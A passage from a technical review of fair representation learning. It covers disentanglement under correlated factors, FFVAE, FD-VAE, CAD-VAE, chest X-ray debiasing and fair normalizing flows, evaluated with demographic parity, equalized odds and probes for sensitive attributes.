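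To test this, the researchers took the 12,600 models from the earlier study and considered every pair of factors, with one as Y and the other as S. They trained more than 90,000 predictors in total, each on 10,000 representations labelled with Y but not S. They then measured

unfairness = average over s of TV(P(Ŷ), P(Ŷ|S=s)).

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the coin example, 50% of all predictions are positive, compared with 25% or 75% within a group, so the unfairness is 25%. A representation's score is its average unfairness over all its prediction tasks.

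Unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets, although Y and S were independent in all of them. Unfairness also varied widely between representations of the same images. For five of the six disentanglement metrics, representations with higher scores tended to be fairer on every dataset. DCI scores correlated most strongly with fairness.

Accuracy could explain this pattern. Disentangled representations also tend to make factors easier to predict, and a perfect predictor of Y cannot be unfair by this measure when Y and S are independent. The researchers therefore compared each representation with the five closest to it in accuracy. If those five had an average DCI score of 0.6 and an average unfairness of 10%, a representation with a DCI score of 0.7 and unfairness of 8% would have an adjusted DCI score of +0.1 and an adjusted unfairness of −2 points. After this adjustment,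 the correlation weakened but remained on most datasets. On SmallNORB, it disappeared for DCI and three other scores.

These results also suggest a way to choose a representation without knowing S, which is to pick the one that gives the most accurate classifier. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on many representations, the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This rule depends heavily on Y and S being independent. If S helps to predict Y, as in most of the earlier sections, the most accurate classifier may be the one that uses S most.

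The study's evidence is correlational because the researchers did not vary disentanglement while keeping everything else about a representation the same. They note that the relationship might differ in another set of models. The images are also much simpler than photographs of people or medical scans, and none of the factors is a real sensitive attribute. The researchers used demographic parity as their only fairness criterion and did not try to remove S, so the results do not show that the representations are safe to share.

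### Correlated factors

Real attributes are rarely independent. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a collection of photographs will contain few tall people with very short feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses this example to explain why correlated factors are harder to disentangle.

Suppose height and foot length are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A VAE is trained on the assumption that the coordinates of Z are independent. If one coordinate represented height and another foot length, the decoder would generate tall people with short feet as often as tall people with long feet. The model would then fit the data 0.74 bits per person worse than it could. This difference is the total correlation of the two factors, which FactorVAE would also penalise in a representation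 that separated them.

The sum and the difference of height and foot length, however, are independent. A model with one coordinate for overall size and another for the length of the feet relative to height can match the data exactly. Such a mixture fits the data better than the true factors do when the factors are correlated, and equally well when they are independent. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if a smooth, reversible function can turn the correlated factors into independent ones, a model with independent coordinates can fit the data perfectly, but only by entangling the factors.

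They then trained 4,260 models to see whether the methods' built-in assumptions could overcome this. Of these, 2,880 used the six label-free methods from the earlier study. They made two factors correlated by favoring training images whose values for those factors lay near a straight line, such as small objects at small azimuths and large objects at large ones. A smaller spread around the line, measured as a fraction of each factor's range, made the correlation stronger. An image of the smallest object at the largest azimuth was about four millionths as likely as an image on the line when the spread was 0.2, and about 36% as likely when it was 0.7.

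To measure entanglement for one pair of factors, they linked factors to coordinates using the importances from DCI and deleted links below a threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which shared coordinates still connect the two factors. If both factors depend on the same coordinate, with importances of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.4.

| Average entanglement score | Spread 0.2 (strong correlation) | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 (weak correlation) | No correlation |
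| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D: object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

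The effect was large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets, where the factors were harder to separate even without a correlation. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE's score rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 with the strongest correlation, which fits the argument that its penalty works against disentanglement in correlated data. In the model with the best DCI score under strong correlation, two coordinates each changed both size and azimuth. One moved along the line that the training images followed and the other at right angles to it, much like the sum and difference of height and foot length.

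Unfairness also rose on all the datasets as the correlation got stronger. Träuble and colleagues measured it by predicting one of the correlated factors and treating the other as S. Some increase might be unavoidable, because even accurate predictions differ between groups with different base rates. But models trained on paired images, described below, were much less unfair at every strength of correlation, so much of the increase seems to come from the representations.

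The usual disentanglement scores, calculated over all the factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, partly because one entangled pair has little effect on an average over many factors. Only DCI showed a clear trend when the researchers calculated it for the two correlated factors alone. Someone checking a representation for fairness would therefore need to examine S and the factors correlated with it separately from the rest, which requires labels for them.

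### Repairs with labels or paired images

The entangled models still retained information about both factors. They could reconstruct images of small objects at large azimuths even when the training data contained no such combination. Their representations of these images also continued the pattern in the training data. This suggested that a simple formula might be enough to separate the factors after training.

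Träuble and colleagues used a small number of images with known size and azimuth to find the two entangled coordinates. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts both factors from those coordinates, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions.

| Average entanglement score, object size and azimuth | No labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
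| Spread 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Spread 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Labelling 100 images removed most of the extra entanglement, although the pair remained more entangled than the others under the strongest correlation. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) similarly reports that, on seven datasets, labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train disentangled models and identify the good ones.

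The linear repair can fail if the mixture involves more than two coordinates or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour or race. Träuble and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the regression with a small neural network and 1,000 labels. This lowered the entanglement of colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but that of colour and azimuth only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labelled images in this test came from a set in which the factors were independent, so a developer working with data about people might need to seek out individuals who don't fit the correlation. To apply either repair, the developer must also know the sensitive attribute for some people, although 100 is far fewer than most adversarial methods require.

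Paired images can replace labels. The remaining 1,380 models were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labels identifying that factor. The training method compares the encoder's outputs for the two images, estimates which coordinate has changed, and averages the others so that they are the same for both.

The impossibility proof suggests why this works. Changing a alone changes both u and v, so a representation that uses u and v needs two coordinates to describe the change between the paired images, while one that uses a and b needs only one. The pairs therefore contain information, absent from single images, that distinguishes the two programs.

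These models often achieved perfect DCI scores, whatever the strength of the correlation. Their unfairness was much lower than that of models trained without pairs, and sometimes zero. This was true even when the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data, so that size, for example, could change only slightly while azimuth stayed fixed.

Neighbouring frames in a video of a moving robot arm can supply such pairs, but Träuble and colleagues warn that the pairs may be impossible to obtain for attributes like sex or race. Nobody can photograph the same person twice with only their race changed, and two different people will differ in many other ways.

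*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the requirement that coordinates be independent. It instead requires that parts of the representations of different images can be recombined according to fixed rules to give valid results, so correlations between factors are not penalized. On Shapes3D, its average DCI score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated. The difference could be due to chance, because there were only three training runs per setting and scores with independent factors varied by about 0.1 between runs. But these scores cover all the factors, and an average of this kind hid the entangled pair in the 2021 study, so they do not establish that the method separated the correlated factors from each other.

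*CAD-VAE* (2025) says that fully separating correlated attributes forces a trade-off between fairness and usefulness, so it adds a third part to the representation for information that Y and S share. Training minimises the remaining dependence between predictions of Y and S, given the shared part. Unlike the methods above, CAD-VAE needs an explicit definition of the sensitive attribute from the start.

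## Disentanglement with labelled attributes: faces and chest X-rays

Without labels, disentanglement tends to mix factors that are correlated in the training data. Developers who have labels for the sensitive attribute S can instead reserve some coordinates for S, train the encoder to keep information about S out of the others, and delete the reserved coordinates before anyone uses the representation.

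### A coordinate for each attribute

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduced FFVAE, a method of this kind. Most earlier methods remove one attribute that the developers choose before training. FFVAE trains one representation with labels for several attributes, and each later user can choose which of them to remove without knowing anyone's sensitive attributes.

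The encoder produces an ordinary block z and reserved coordinates b₁ to b_k, one for each yes/no attribute s₁ to s_k. Training maximises

E[log p(X|z,b) + α·log p(s|b)] − γ·KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z)q(b₁)…q(b_k)) − KL(q(z,b|X) ‖ p(z,b)).

The four terms have different purposes:

1. The reconstruction term rewards the decoder for rebuilding X from all the coordinates.
2. The predictiveness term, weighted by α, rewards each reserved coordinate for predicting its own attribute. The model uses σ(b_j) as the probability, so a value of 2 on the coordinate for glasses means an 88% chance that the person wears them.
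3. The disentanglement term, weighted by γ, penalises dependence between z and the reserved coordinates, and among the reserved coordinates. It resembles FactorVAE's penalty but treats z as a single unit, so the coordinates within z may depend on each other.
4. The last term is the usual VAE charge for information.

The second and third terms only work together. Suppose b encodes a person's gender in half of the photographs and is 0 in the rest, while z is a coin toss in the first half and records the gender in the second. Then z and b are independent, so the third term is zero, but z alone still gives the right gender for 75% of people. A large α prevents this by pushing b to capture gender in every photograph.

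A user can remove one attribute by deleting its coordinate or replacing it with random noise. Protecting a subgroup defined by several attributes requires deleting all of their coordinates, because demographic parity for each attribute separately would not protect the subgroup. For example, if equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men apply for loans, a lender who approves only the young women and older men approves half of each gender and half of each age group, but no older women.

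### Shapes, neighbourhoods and celebrities

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on a version of dSprites in which an object's shape was correlated with its horizontal position. They trained the encoder with labels for shape and size, deleted the coordinate for shape, and trained a neural network to predict whether the object was on the left or the right. The gap between shapes in the rate of positive predictions almost disappeared, with very little loss of accuracy. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, they deleted the coordinate most correlated with shape, which narrowed the gap by no more than about five percentage points.

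That result was possible only if the two base rates were fairly close. If two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 60%, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity must be wrong for at least 5% of people, and this minimum rises as the difference grows.

The researchers also froze the encoder and trained new neural networks to predict shape from the remaining coordinates. These probes were nonlinear but small, with two hidden layers, and the researchers tried no other kind. Increasing α made shape harder to predict, as the photograph example suggests. The probes did worse than a classifier that received the true values of the other factors, including position. Position is itself a clue to shape, so either the encoders had lost some detail about the other factors or the probes had missed some of what was there.

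They searched a range of settings for every method, so the tuning was reasonably even. But β-VAE and FactorVAE did not use attribute labels, and no adversarial method was included. The comparison shows that labels help disentanglement, but not whether disentanglement works better than adversarial training with the same labels.

The real data in Communities and Crime were harder. The dataset contains statistics on 1,994 neighbourhoods, and the task was to predict violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the percentage of people who speak English poorly. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods, but it did not have the best trade-off for every combination of attributes. These attributes are correlated, so the reserved coordinates cannot all predict their attributes well and also be independent of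 each other.

Creager and colleagues used CelebA to predict heavy makeup, with being male, being chubby and wearing glasses as the sensitive attributes. They examined each attribute and 12 subgroups defined by pairs of attributes. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate than β-VAE at every size of gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE produced no solution with a small gap. No method did well for every subgroup.

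Part of the fairness on CelebA came from noise. The researchers trained their classifiers on random draws from each photograph's distribution of z. When they used the mean of each distribution instead, accuracy rose but the gaps became much larger. A recipient who had the means, or could average many draws, might therefore undo much of the protection. The researchers did not report a probe for S on either real dataset.

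*Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues, 2021) introduces GroupVAE, which trains on pairs of images instead of attribute labels. Each pair shares either its sensitive or its non-sensitive attributes, and training penalises differences between the two images in the block of the representation that encodes the shared attributes. But the researchers used attribute labels for the whole dataset to find the pairs.

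After searching a grid of settings for both methods, they report smaller gaps for GroupVAE than for FFVAE, but their evidence is weak. On the biased dSprites images, even an ordinary network had a gap below 0.01, leaving little to improve. On CelebA, they report that an ordinary network predicted baldness with 97.9% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 0.99 between men and women. A gap that large would mean predicting baldness for almost everyone of one gender and almost nobody of the other, which cannot be 97.9% accurate unless nearly all the men are bald. They also report that GroupVAE predicted attractiveness with 97.9% accuracy, which is implausible when a network trained directly on the photographs reached 79.9%. They did not train a probe to predict S.

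### Information that belongs in both blocks

FFVAE has a more basic problem when S and Y are correlated. If z reveals Y and b reveals S, the dependence between the blocks is at least as large as the dependence between the labels:

I(z;b) ≥ I(Y;S).

Suppose two groups are equally large, and Y is positive for 80% of one and 20% of the other. Then I(Y;S) is 0.28 bits, so the disentanglement term can reach zero only if z loses information about Y or b loses information about S. FFVAE trains b to predict S but does not use Y. Features that predict both Y and S therefore tend to move into b, and deleting b removes them too.

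Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) measured this on CelebA in *README*, with gender as S and the photo labellers' judgements of attractiveness as Y. They trained classifiers on each part of the representations learned by FFVAE and by their own method, FD-VAE.

| Accuracy on CelebA | Attractiveness | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FFVAE, coordinates to delete | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| FFVAE, coordinates to keep | 62.7% | 69.1% |
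| FD-VAE, target block | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| FD-VAE, sensitive block | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| FD-VAE, shared block | 67.2% | 68.9% |

The coordinates that FFVAE deletes predicted attractiveness better than the ones it keeps, and the ones it keeps still predicted gender with 69.1% accuracy. That indicates leakage, even though always guessing "woman" would score somewhat above 50% because women outnumber men in CelebA.

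### A third block

FD-VAE divides its representation into three blocks of 20 coordinates, one for the target Y, one for the sensitive attribute S and one for the information they share. Two classifiers train the target block to predict Y and the sensitive block to predict S. Two adversaries penalise the target block for revealing S and the sensitive block for revealing Y. A feature that predicts both attributes is penalised in either block, so training pushes it into the shared one. This method needs labels for Y during training, while FFVAE was meant for tasks that are not yet known at that stage.

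For the final prediction, FD-VAE deletes the sensitive block and passes the shared block through an extra layer, trained against another adversary to remove gender. It then adds the result to the target block. Park and colleagues tested the parts of this design by adding them one at a time.

| What predicts attractiveness | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FFVAE | 17.7 points | 62.7% |
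| Two blocks, with labels for Y | 15.6 points | 65.3% |
| Two blocks, with labels for Y and adversaries | 3.4 points | 64.1% |
| Three blocks, shared block deleted | 1.8 points | 60.3% |
| Three blocks, shared block kept | 19.8 points | 67.1% |
| Three blocks, shared block filtered (FD-VAE) | 1.3 points | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the adversaries. With them, two blocks had the same accuracy as the full method, and the gap was only about two points larger.

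Some of FD-VAE's other small gaps come from a classifier that is barely more accurate than guessing. For wavy hair, it recognised 3.8% of the men who had it and 17.2% of the women. The gap was 13.4 points, compared with 21.1 for FFVAE, but accuracy averaged over the four combinations of gender and hair was 52.9%. On UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity, FD-VAE's gap in predicting whether someone was young was 2.0 points, but its accuracy was 54.1% on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%.

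The classifiers in the first table are new probes trained on each block separately. Park and colleagues report no probe of the combined input that the final classifier receives. They used the same total number of coordinates for every method and do not describe how they tuned the other methods.

Later methods keep the shared block but define it through conditional mutual information. *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) directs correlated information into a "sensitive relevant" code and aims to make the predictions of Y and S provide no further information about each other once this code is known. It estimates any remaining dependence by comparing groups of images with the same attribute labels. *CAD-VAE* calls this approach indirect and proposes a loss that it presents as direct.

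CAD-VAE has four blocks: 32 coordinates each for the target (z_Y), the sensitive attribute (z_S) and the shared information (z_R), and 416 for everything else. One classifier predicts Y from z_Y and z_R together, and another predicts S from z_S and z_R. The goal is

I(Ŷ;Ŝ|z_R) = 0.

Computing this quantity is hard, so the encoder minimises

−H(Ŷ|z_S) − H(Ŝ|z_Y)

instead. Two further classifiers try to predict Y from z_S alone and S from z_Y alone, and the encoder tries to make their predictions uncertain. This is the entropy term of *Learning Not to Learn*, applied in both directions. A separate loss stops z_R from absorbing everything about Y and S, so that z_Y and z_S still have something to add.

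The replacement is weaker than the goal. In the derivation, it is a lower bound on the part of the conditional mutual information that the encoder can change, so making it small doesn't necessarily make that part small. As in the earlier coin-toss examples, z_S could be independent of Ŷ, which satisfies the loss, and still determine Ŷ once z_R is known.

In the classification tests, though, the final classifier received only z_Y, so it matters only whether z_Y alone reveals S, which the loss does address. The tasks below were to recognise smiling in CelebA and people over 35 in UTKFace, with gender as S. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

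| | FFVAE | FADES | CAD-VAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, accuracy | 89.2% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| CelebA, equalized odds gap | 7.6 points | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |
| CelebA, demographic parity gap | 7.2 points | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| UTKFace, accuracy | 76.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| UTKFace, equalized odds gap | 26.9 points | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |
| UTKFace, demographic parity gap | 20.1 points | 13.9 points | 13.7 points |

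Tuning was more even across methods than in most of these studies. Every method used the same architecture and number of coordinates, and a grid search selected each method's settings for equalized odds. Tuning for equalized odds helps explain why FFVAE, which aims at demographic parity, had the smallest demographic parity gap of the three on CelebA.

Smiling is a relatively easy test. For attractiveness, CAD-VAE had an accuracy of 77.3% and an equalized odds gap of 26.8 points, compared with gaps of 30.8 for FADES and 35.9 for FFVAE. For blond hair, the gaps were 10.5 points for CAD-VAE, 11.8 for FADES and 30.1 for FFVAE.

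*CAD-VAE* reports no new probe for S. Its evidence of removal is a set of two-dimensional plots of z_Y for coloured digits, in which the colours look evenly mixed. Reducing 32 coordinates to two can hide a pattern that a classifier would find. The small gaps show that one trained classifier treated men and women similarly, but they don't show that z_Y is safe to share.

### Who decides about the shared block

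CAD-VAE's shared block holds features that predict both the target label and the sensitive label, including proxies whose legitimacy is disputed. Replacing the sensitive and shared blocks together in photographs of faces added makeup when the model changed men into women, and moustaches when it changed women into men. Makeup may well affect whether people call a photograph attractive, and it is also strong evidence of gender. Training can detect such features, but the labels do not show whether a decision should be allowed to depend on them.

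Car insurance has the same problem. Engine size and shoe size both predict sex, and both predict accidents if men and women have different accident rates. A method trained only on labels for sex and accidents could put both features in the shared block, mixed across the same coordinates. An insurer that is allowed to use engine size but not shoe size could not keep the block without using shoe size, or delete it without losing engine size. It would need to specify the permitted features separately.

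In practice, developers decide how to handle the shared block, often through a setting that looks purely technical. FD-VAE filters the block, while CAD-VAE withholds it from the classifier. In Park and colleagues' test, keeping the block instead of deleting it raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points but widened the gap between men and women by 18. Setting the weight on CAD-VAE's conditional mutual information loss is a similar choice. On CelebA, raising the weight to 5 improved both accuracy and fairness, and raising it further kept narrowing the gap but reduced accuracy.

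Developers could supply the blocks separately and leave the decision to each user. But the shared block reveals S, so this would not work for an owner who wants to share data without disclosing S.

### Eight groups of X-ray patients

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, applied labelled disentanglement to CheXpert. They used one encoder with two outputs, a disease representation and a demographic representation, each with 128 coordinates. Hospitals would use only the disease representation and would not need patients' demographic labels. Training combines three components:

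1. Labels for the disease train the first representation, and labels for age, sex and ethnicity train the second.
2. Two decorrelation penalties act on the disease representation. One reduces its covariance with the demographic representation among patients with the same diagnosis. The other compares distances, and penalises the encoder if patients who are close together in one representation also tend to be close together in the other.
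3. An alignment loss pulls together patients with the same diagnosis, especially if they differ in age, sex or ethnicity. To avoid erasing real differences between cases, it learns three typical patterns for each diagnosis and gives more weight to pairs with similar patterns.

The two decorrelation penalties have slightly different goals. Like class-conditional invariance, the covariance penalty allows the representation to differ between groups if their disease rates differ. The distance penalty applies to all patients together, so it also discourages differences that come from disease rates.

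Sun and colleagues tested four tasks (no finding, enlarged heart, pleural effusion and pneumothorax) on 34,809 images. They divided patients into eight groups by sex, age (below or above 60) and whether they were White. The table gives averages over the four tasks. DANN is the gradient reversal method, and GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.

| | Ordinary training | DANN | GroupDRO | New method |
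| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for diagnosis | 83.80% | 81.83% | 82.07% | 83.36% |
| Equalized odds gap | 15.41 points | 15.73 points | 12.43 points | 10.86 points |
| AUROC gap | 5.95 points | 5.56 points | 5.42 points | 5.01 points |
| Probe's accuracy, sex | 86.22% | 85.95% | 85.63% | 82.50% |
| Probe's accuracy, age | 72.32% | 70.94% | 71.98% | 69.43% |
| Probe's accuracy, ethnicity | 62.00% | 61.94% | 61.51% | 59.35% |

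The equalized odds gap fell by almost a third, while AUROC dropped by less than half a percentage point. The components worked only in combination. Labels alone left a gap of 16.67 points. Adding decorrelation reduced it to 14.28, but adding the alignment loss without decorrelation raised it to 17.72. The change in the AUROC gap is less convincing, because chance accounts for part of any such gap and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

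The probes, new neural networks trained on the frozen disease representations, show that most of the demographic information remained. Assuming that guessing sex is right half the time, the probe's advantage over guessing fell from 36.2 to 32.5 percentage points, or by about a tenth. The researchers do not report trying other kinds of probe, which might have recovered more.

Sun and colleagues also propose a measure called DRAR, which compares the overall geometry of the disease representation with that of a reference model trained to predict age, sex and ethnicity. By this measure, their method removed 59% of the demographic structure. The comparison depends mostly on the directions in which patients vary most, so a coordinate that separates men from women by a tiny distance would hardly affect it, even though a probe could still use that coordinate. The probe's score of 82.5% would be more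 useful to a hospital that wanted to hide patients' sex.

They chose the number of typical patterns using validation data but do not describe how they tuned the competing methods. DANN's poor result may therefore be due as much to its settings as to gradient reversal.

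## When removal works: effects on fairness in tabular data and X-rays

Most of the methods in the earlier sections left much of the sensitive attribute S in the representation Z, so we cannot tell from their results how successful removal affects decisions. Parikh and colleagues used a method that removes nearly all of S from tabular data, and measured the effect on fairness in five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The effect depended mainly on whether the groups had different base rates, and on whether the method made Z look the same across groups as a whole or only among people with the same outcome Y.

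### Two kinds of invariance

Marginal invariance gives demographic parity for any classifier that uses only Z, because if Z has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions (see the section on *Learning Not to Learn*). Class-conditional invariance gives equalized odds, because the predictions then have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome.

When base rates differ, a useful classifier cannot have both. Suppose a disease affects 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, and Z is a single yes/no sign found in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in each group.

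| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share with a positive prediction | 38% | 26% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 63% | 31% |

Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f. The share of positive predictions in a group with base rate π is then f + π(t − f). If the base rates differ, these shares are equal only when t = f, which means the prediction is unrelated to the disease.

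Calibration by group fails under both kinds of invariance. In the table, the same sign means a 63% risk in one group and 31% in the other. Under marginal invariance, the average risk score is the same in both groups, but a calibrated score would average 30% in group 0 and 10% in group 1.

### A minimum for the errors

Demographic parity also sets a minimum for the error rates, a result that Parikh and colleagues credit to Daniel McNamara and others. Let e₀ and e₁ be the share of wrong predictions in each group, and π₀ and π₁ the base rates. Then

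e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that under parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their shares of actual positives. Let π be the share of a group that is actually positive, r the share that receives a positive prediction, and e the error rate. Then π − r equals the share of missed cases minus the share of false alarms. Since e is the sum of those two shares, |π − r| ≤ e. Under parity r is the same in both groups, so e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

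If 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 are positive cases, and a classifier predicts positive at the same rate for both groups, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. If the classifier predicts positive for 20% of each group, each group has an error rate of at least 10%. If it predicts positive for 30% of each, group 0 can have no errors, but group 1 has an error rate of at least 20%.

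Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If group 0 makes up 90% of the population, the 30% rule could be wrong for only 2% of people overall, while the 20% rule would be wrong for at least 10%. A developer who maximizes overall accuracy under parity would therefore put all of the unavoidable errors on the minority.

If parity is only approximate, with positive prediction rates that differ by Δ between groups, the minimum falls to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ. Some other criteria, such as accuracy parity, have no such minimum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes accuracy parity as requiring equal error rates across groups, which a perfect classifier achieves whatever the base rates. Zhao and Gordon show that hiding group membership can help achieve accuracy parity, provided the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups.

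### Fair normalizing flows

Parikh and colleagues mainly used the method from *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021). A normalizing flow is a reversible neural network, so anyone who has the network can calculate the input from the output. A single one-to-one encoder keeps all the information about S (see the section on tabular data). Fair normalizing flows avoid this by using a separate encoder for each group, so that a person in group 0 and a different kind of person in group 1 can get the same Z.

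Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that each form two clusters.

| | Centre of the cluster | Outcome | Centre after encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | (3, 3) | Positive | (3, 3) |
| Group 0 | (−3, 3) | Negative | (−3, 3) |
| Group 1 | (−3, −3) | Positive | (3, 3) |
| Group 1 | (3, −3) | Negative | (−3, 3) |

Before encoding, the second coordinate reveals the group. The encoder for group 0 changes nothing, and the encoder for group 1 reverses the signs of both coordinates. After encoding, the two groups occupy the same positions, and the first coordinate shows the outcome for everyone.

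Reversibility also makes it possible to calculate how common each value of Z is in each group. Developers trace the value back to the input it came from and correct for stretching: a flow that doubles every number, for example, halves the density. The best possible adversary guesses the group in which the value is more common. If both groups count equally, its accuracy is

(1 + Δ)/2,

where Δ is now the total variation between the two groups' distributions of Z. Gradient descent cannot reduce Δ directly, so training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the distributions, which limit it. No adversary takes part in the training.

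On the census dataset Adult, with sex as S, this calculation capped any adversary's accuracy at 61%, and a new neural network reached 60%. Balunović and colleagues also attacked representations from the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. A network like the one used in training predicted sex correctly for 72% of people, and a larger one for 85%. The flows predicted income with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for the adversarial method.

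The cap depends on how well developers can estimate the distribution of the original data in each group, which is easier for a table with a few columns than for images. The owner must also know S for every person, because S determines which encoder to use.

For tables of categories there is a simpler version. It ranks the possible rows by how common they are in each group and gives rows of the same rank the same code. Here is an invented example with three types of worker:

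| | Share of group 0 | Code in group 0 | Share of group 1 | Code in group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type P | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| Type Q | 30% | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| Type R | 20% | 3 | 50% | 1 |

Both groups now have 50% of people with code 1, 30% with code 2 and 20% with code 3, so knowing someone's code doesn't help predict their group. But if type R has high incomes and type P low ones, code 1 means a low income in group 0 and a high income in group 1, so no single classifier can be right about both groups. To limit these errors, Balunović and colleagues also offer a pairing within each predicted outcome, and an adjustable weight γ controls how often the encoder uses each pairing.

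### Five tabular datasets

Parikh and colleagues predicted income on Adult, high-level occupations in a Dutch census and credit card default in Taiwan, all with sex as S. On COMPAS they predicted reoffending, with race as S. On Communities and Crime they predicted violent crime, with S indicating whether a neighbourhood's share of Black residents was above the median.

They varied the base rates by deleting positive examples. For the main results, they deleted half of the positive examples in the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch training data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men in high-level occupations. They used γ = 1, the strongest setting, for both the marginal and class-conditional versions of the flows. They then trained five probes (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks) on people set aside for this purpose, and reported the highest score.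 The Dutch results are averages over three runs.

| Dutch census | Ordinary training | Marginal version | Class-conditional version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's AUROC for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| The same, among people with the same outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Calibration gap | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
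| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average score is from the actual base rate. The marginal version hid sex almost completely and nearly achieved parity, but it made equalized odds and calibration much worse. Sex was also still as easy to predict as before among people with the same outcome. Linear erasure can leave this kind of leakage too. The class-conditional version kept nearly all the accuracy and left most of the parity gap, as expected from the theory.

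The marginal version reduced the parity gap to 0.05 or less on the other four datasets as well. Its effect on equalized odds varied.

| Equalized odds gap (AUROC for the task) | Ordinary training | Marginal version | Class-conditional version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.28 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.79) | 0.08 (0.86) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.67) | 0.28 (0.85) |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 (0.75) | 0.14 (0.68) | 0.01 (0.75) |
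| COMPAS | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.11 (0.64) | 0.04 (0.69) |

The class-conditional version widened the gap on only one dataset, Communities and Crime. This may be chance, because the test set has only 400 neighbourhoods and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three runs. The class-conditional version also made calibration worse on all five datasets, especially Adult, where the calibration gap grew from 0.02 to 0.15.

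The evidence for the class-conditional version is weaker than these averages suggest. In the paper's list of individual runs, the equalized odds gaps are 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, 0.06 or 0.07 on the Dutch data, and 0.07 or 0.08 on Taiwan credit. By these figures, the method did worse than ordinary training on Adult and about as well on the other two. The listed Adult runs also left sex highly predictable among people with the same outcome (AUROC 0.78 to 0.83). They therefore cast doubt on how reliably the method removes the sensitive attribute, but don't contradict the proof, which assumes that removal succeeded.

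The results for the marginal version depend on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the difference between true and false positive rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the marginal version had a wider equalized odds gap than ordinary training only on the Dutch data (0.22 compared with 0.06). On Adult, its gap shrank to 0.06, but mainly because it predicted a high income for very few people of either sex.

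Parity alone does not require losses as large as those on the Dutch data. At the natural base rates of 33% and 63%, the marginal version's error rates for women and men added up to 0.70, more than twice the minimum of about 0.30. Parikh and colleagues also tested equalising the distribution of the final scores instead of the whole representation, using the data with altered base rates. The parity gap was again about 0.01, but the AUROC was 0.81 rather than 0.71.

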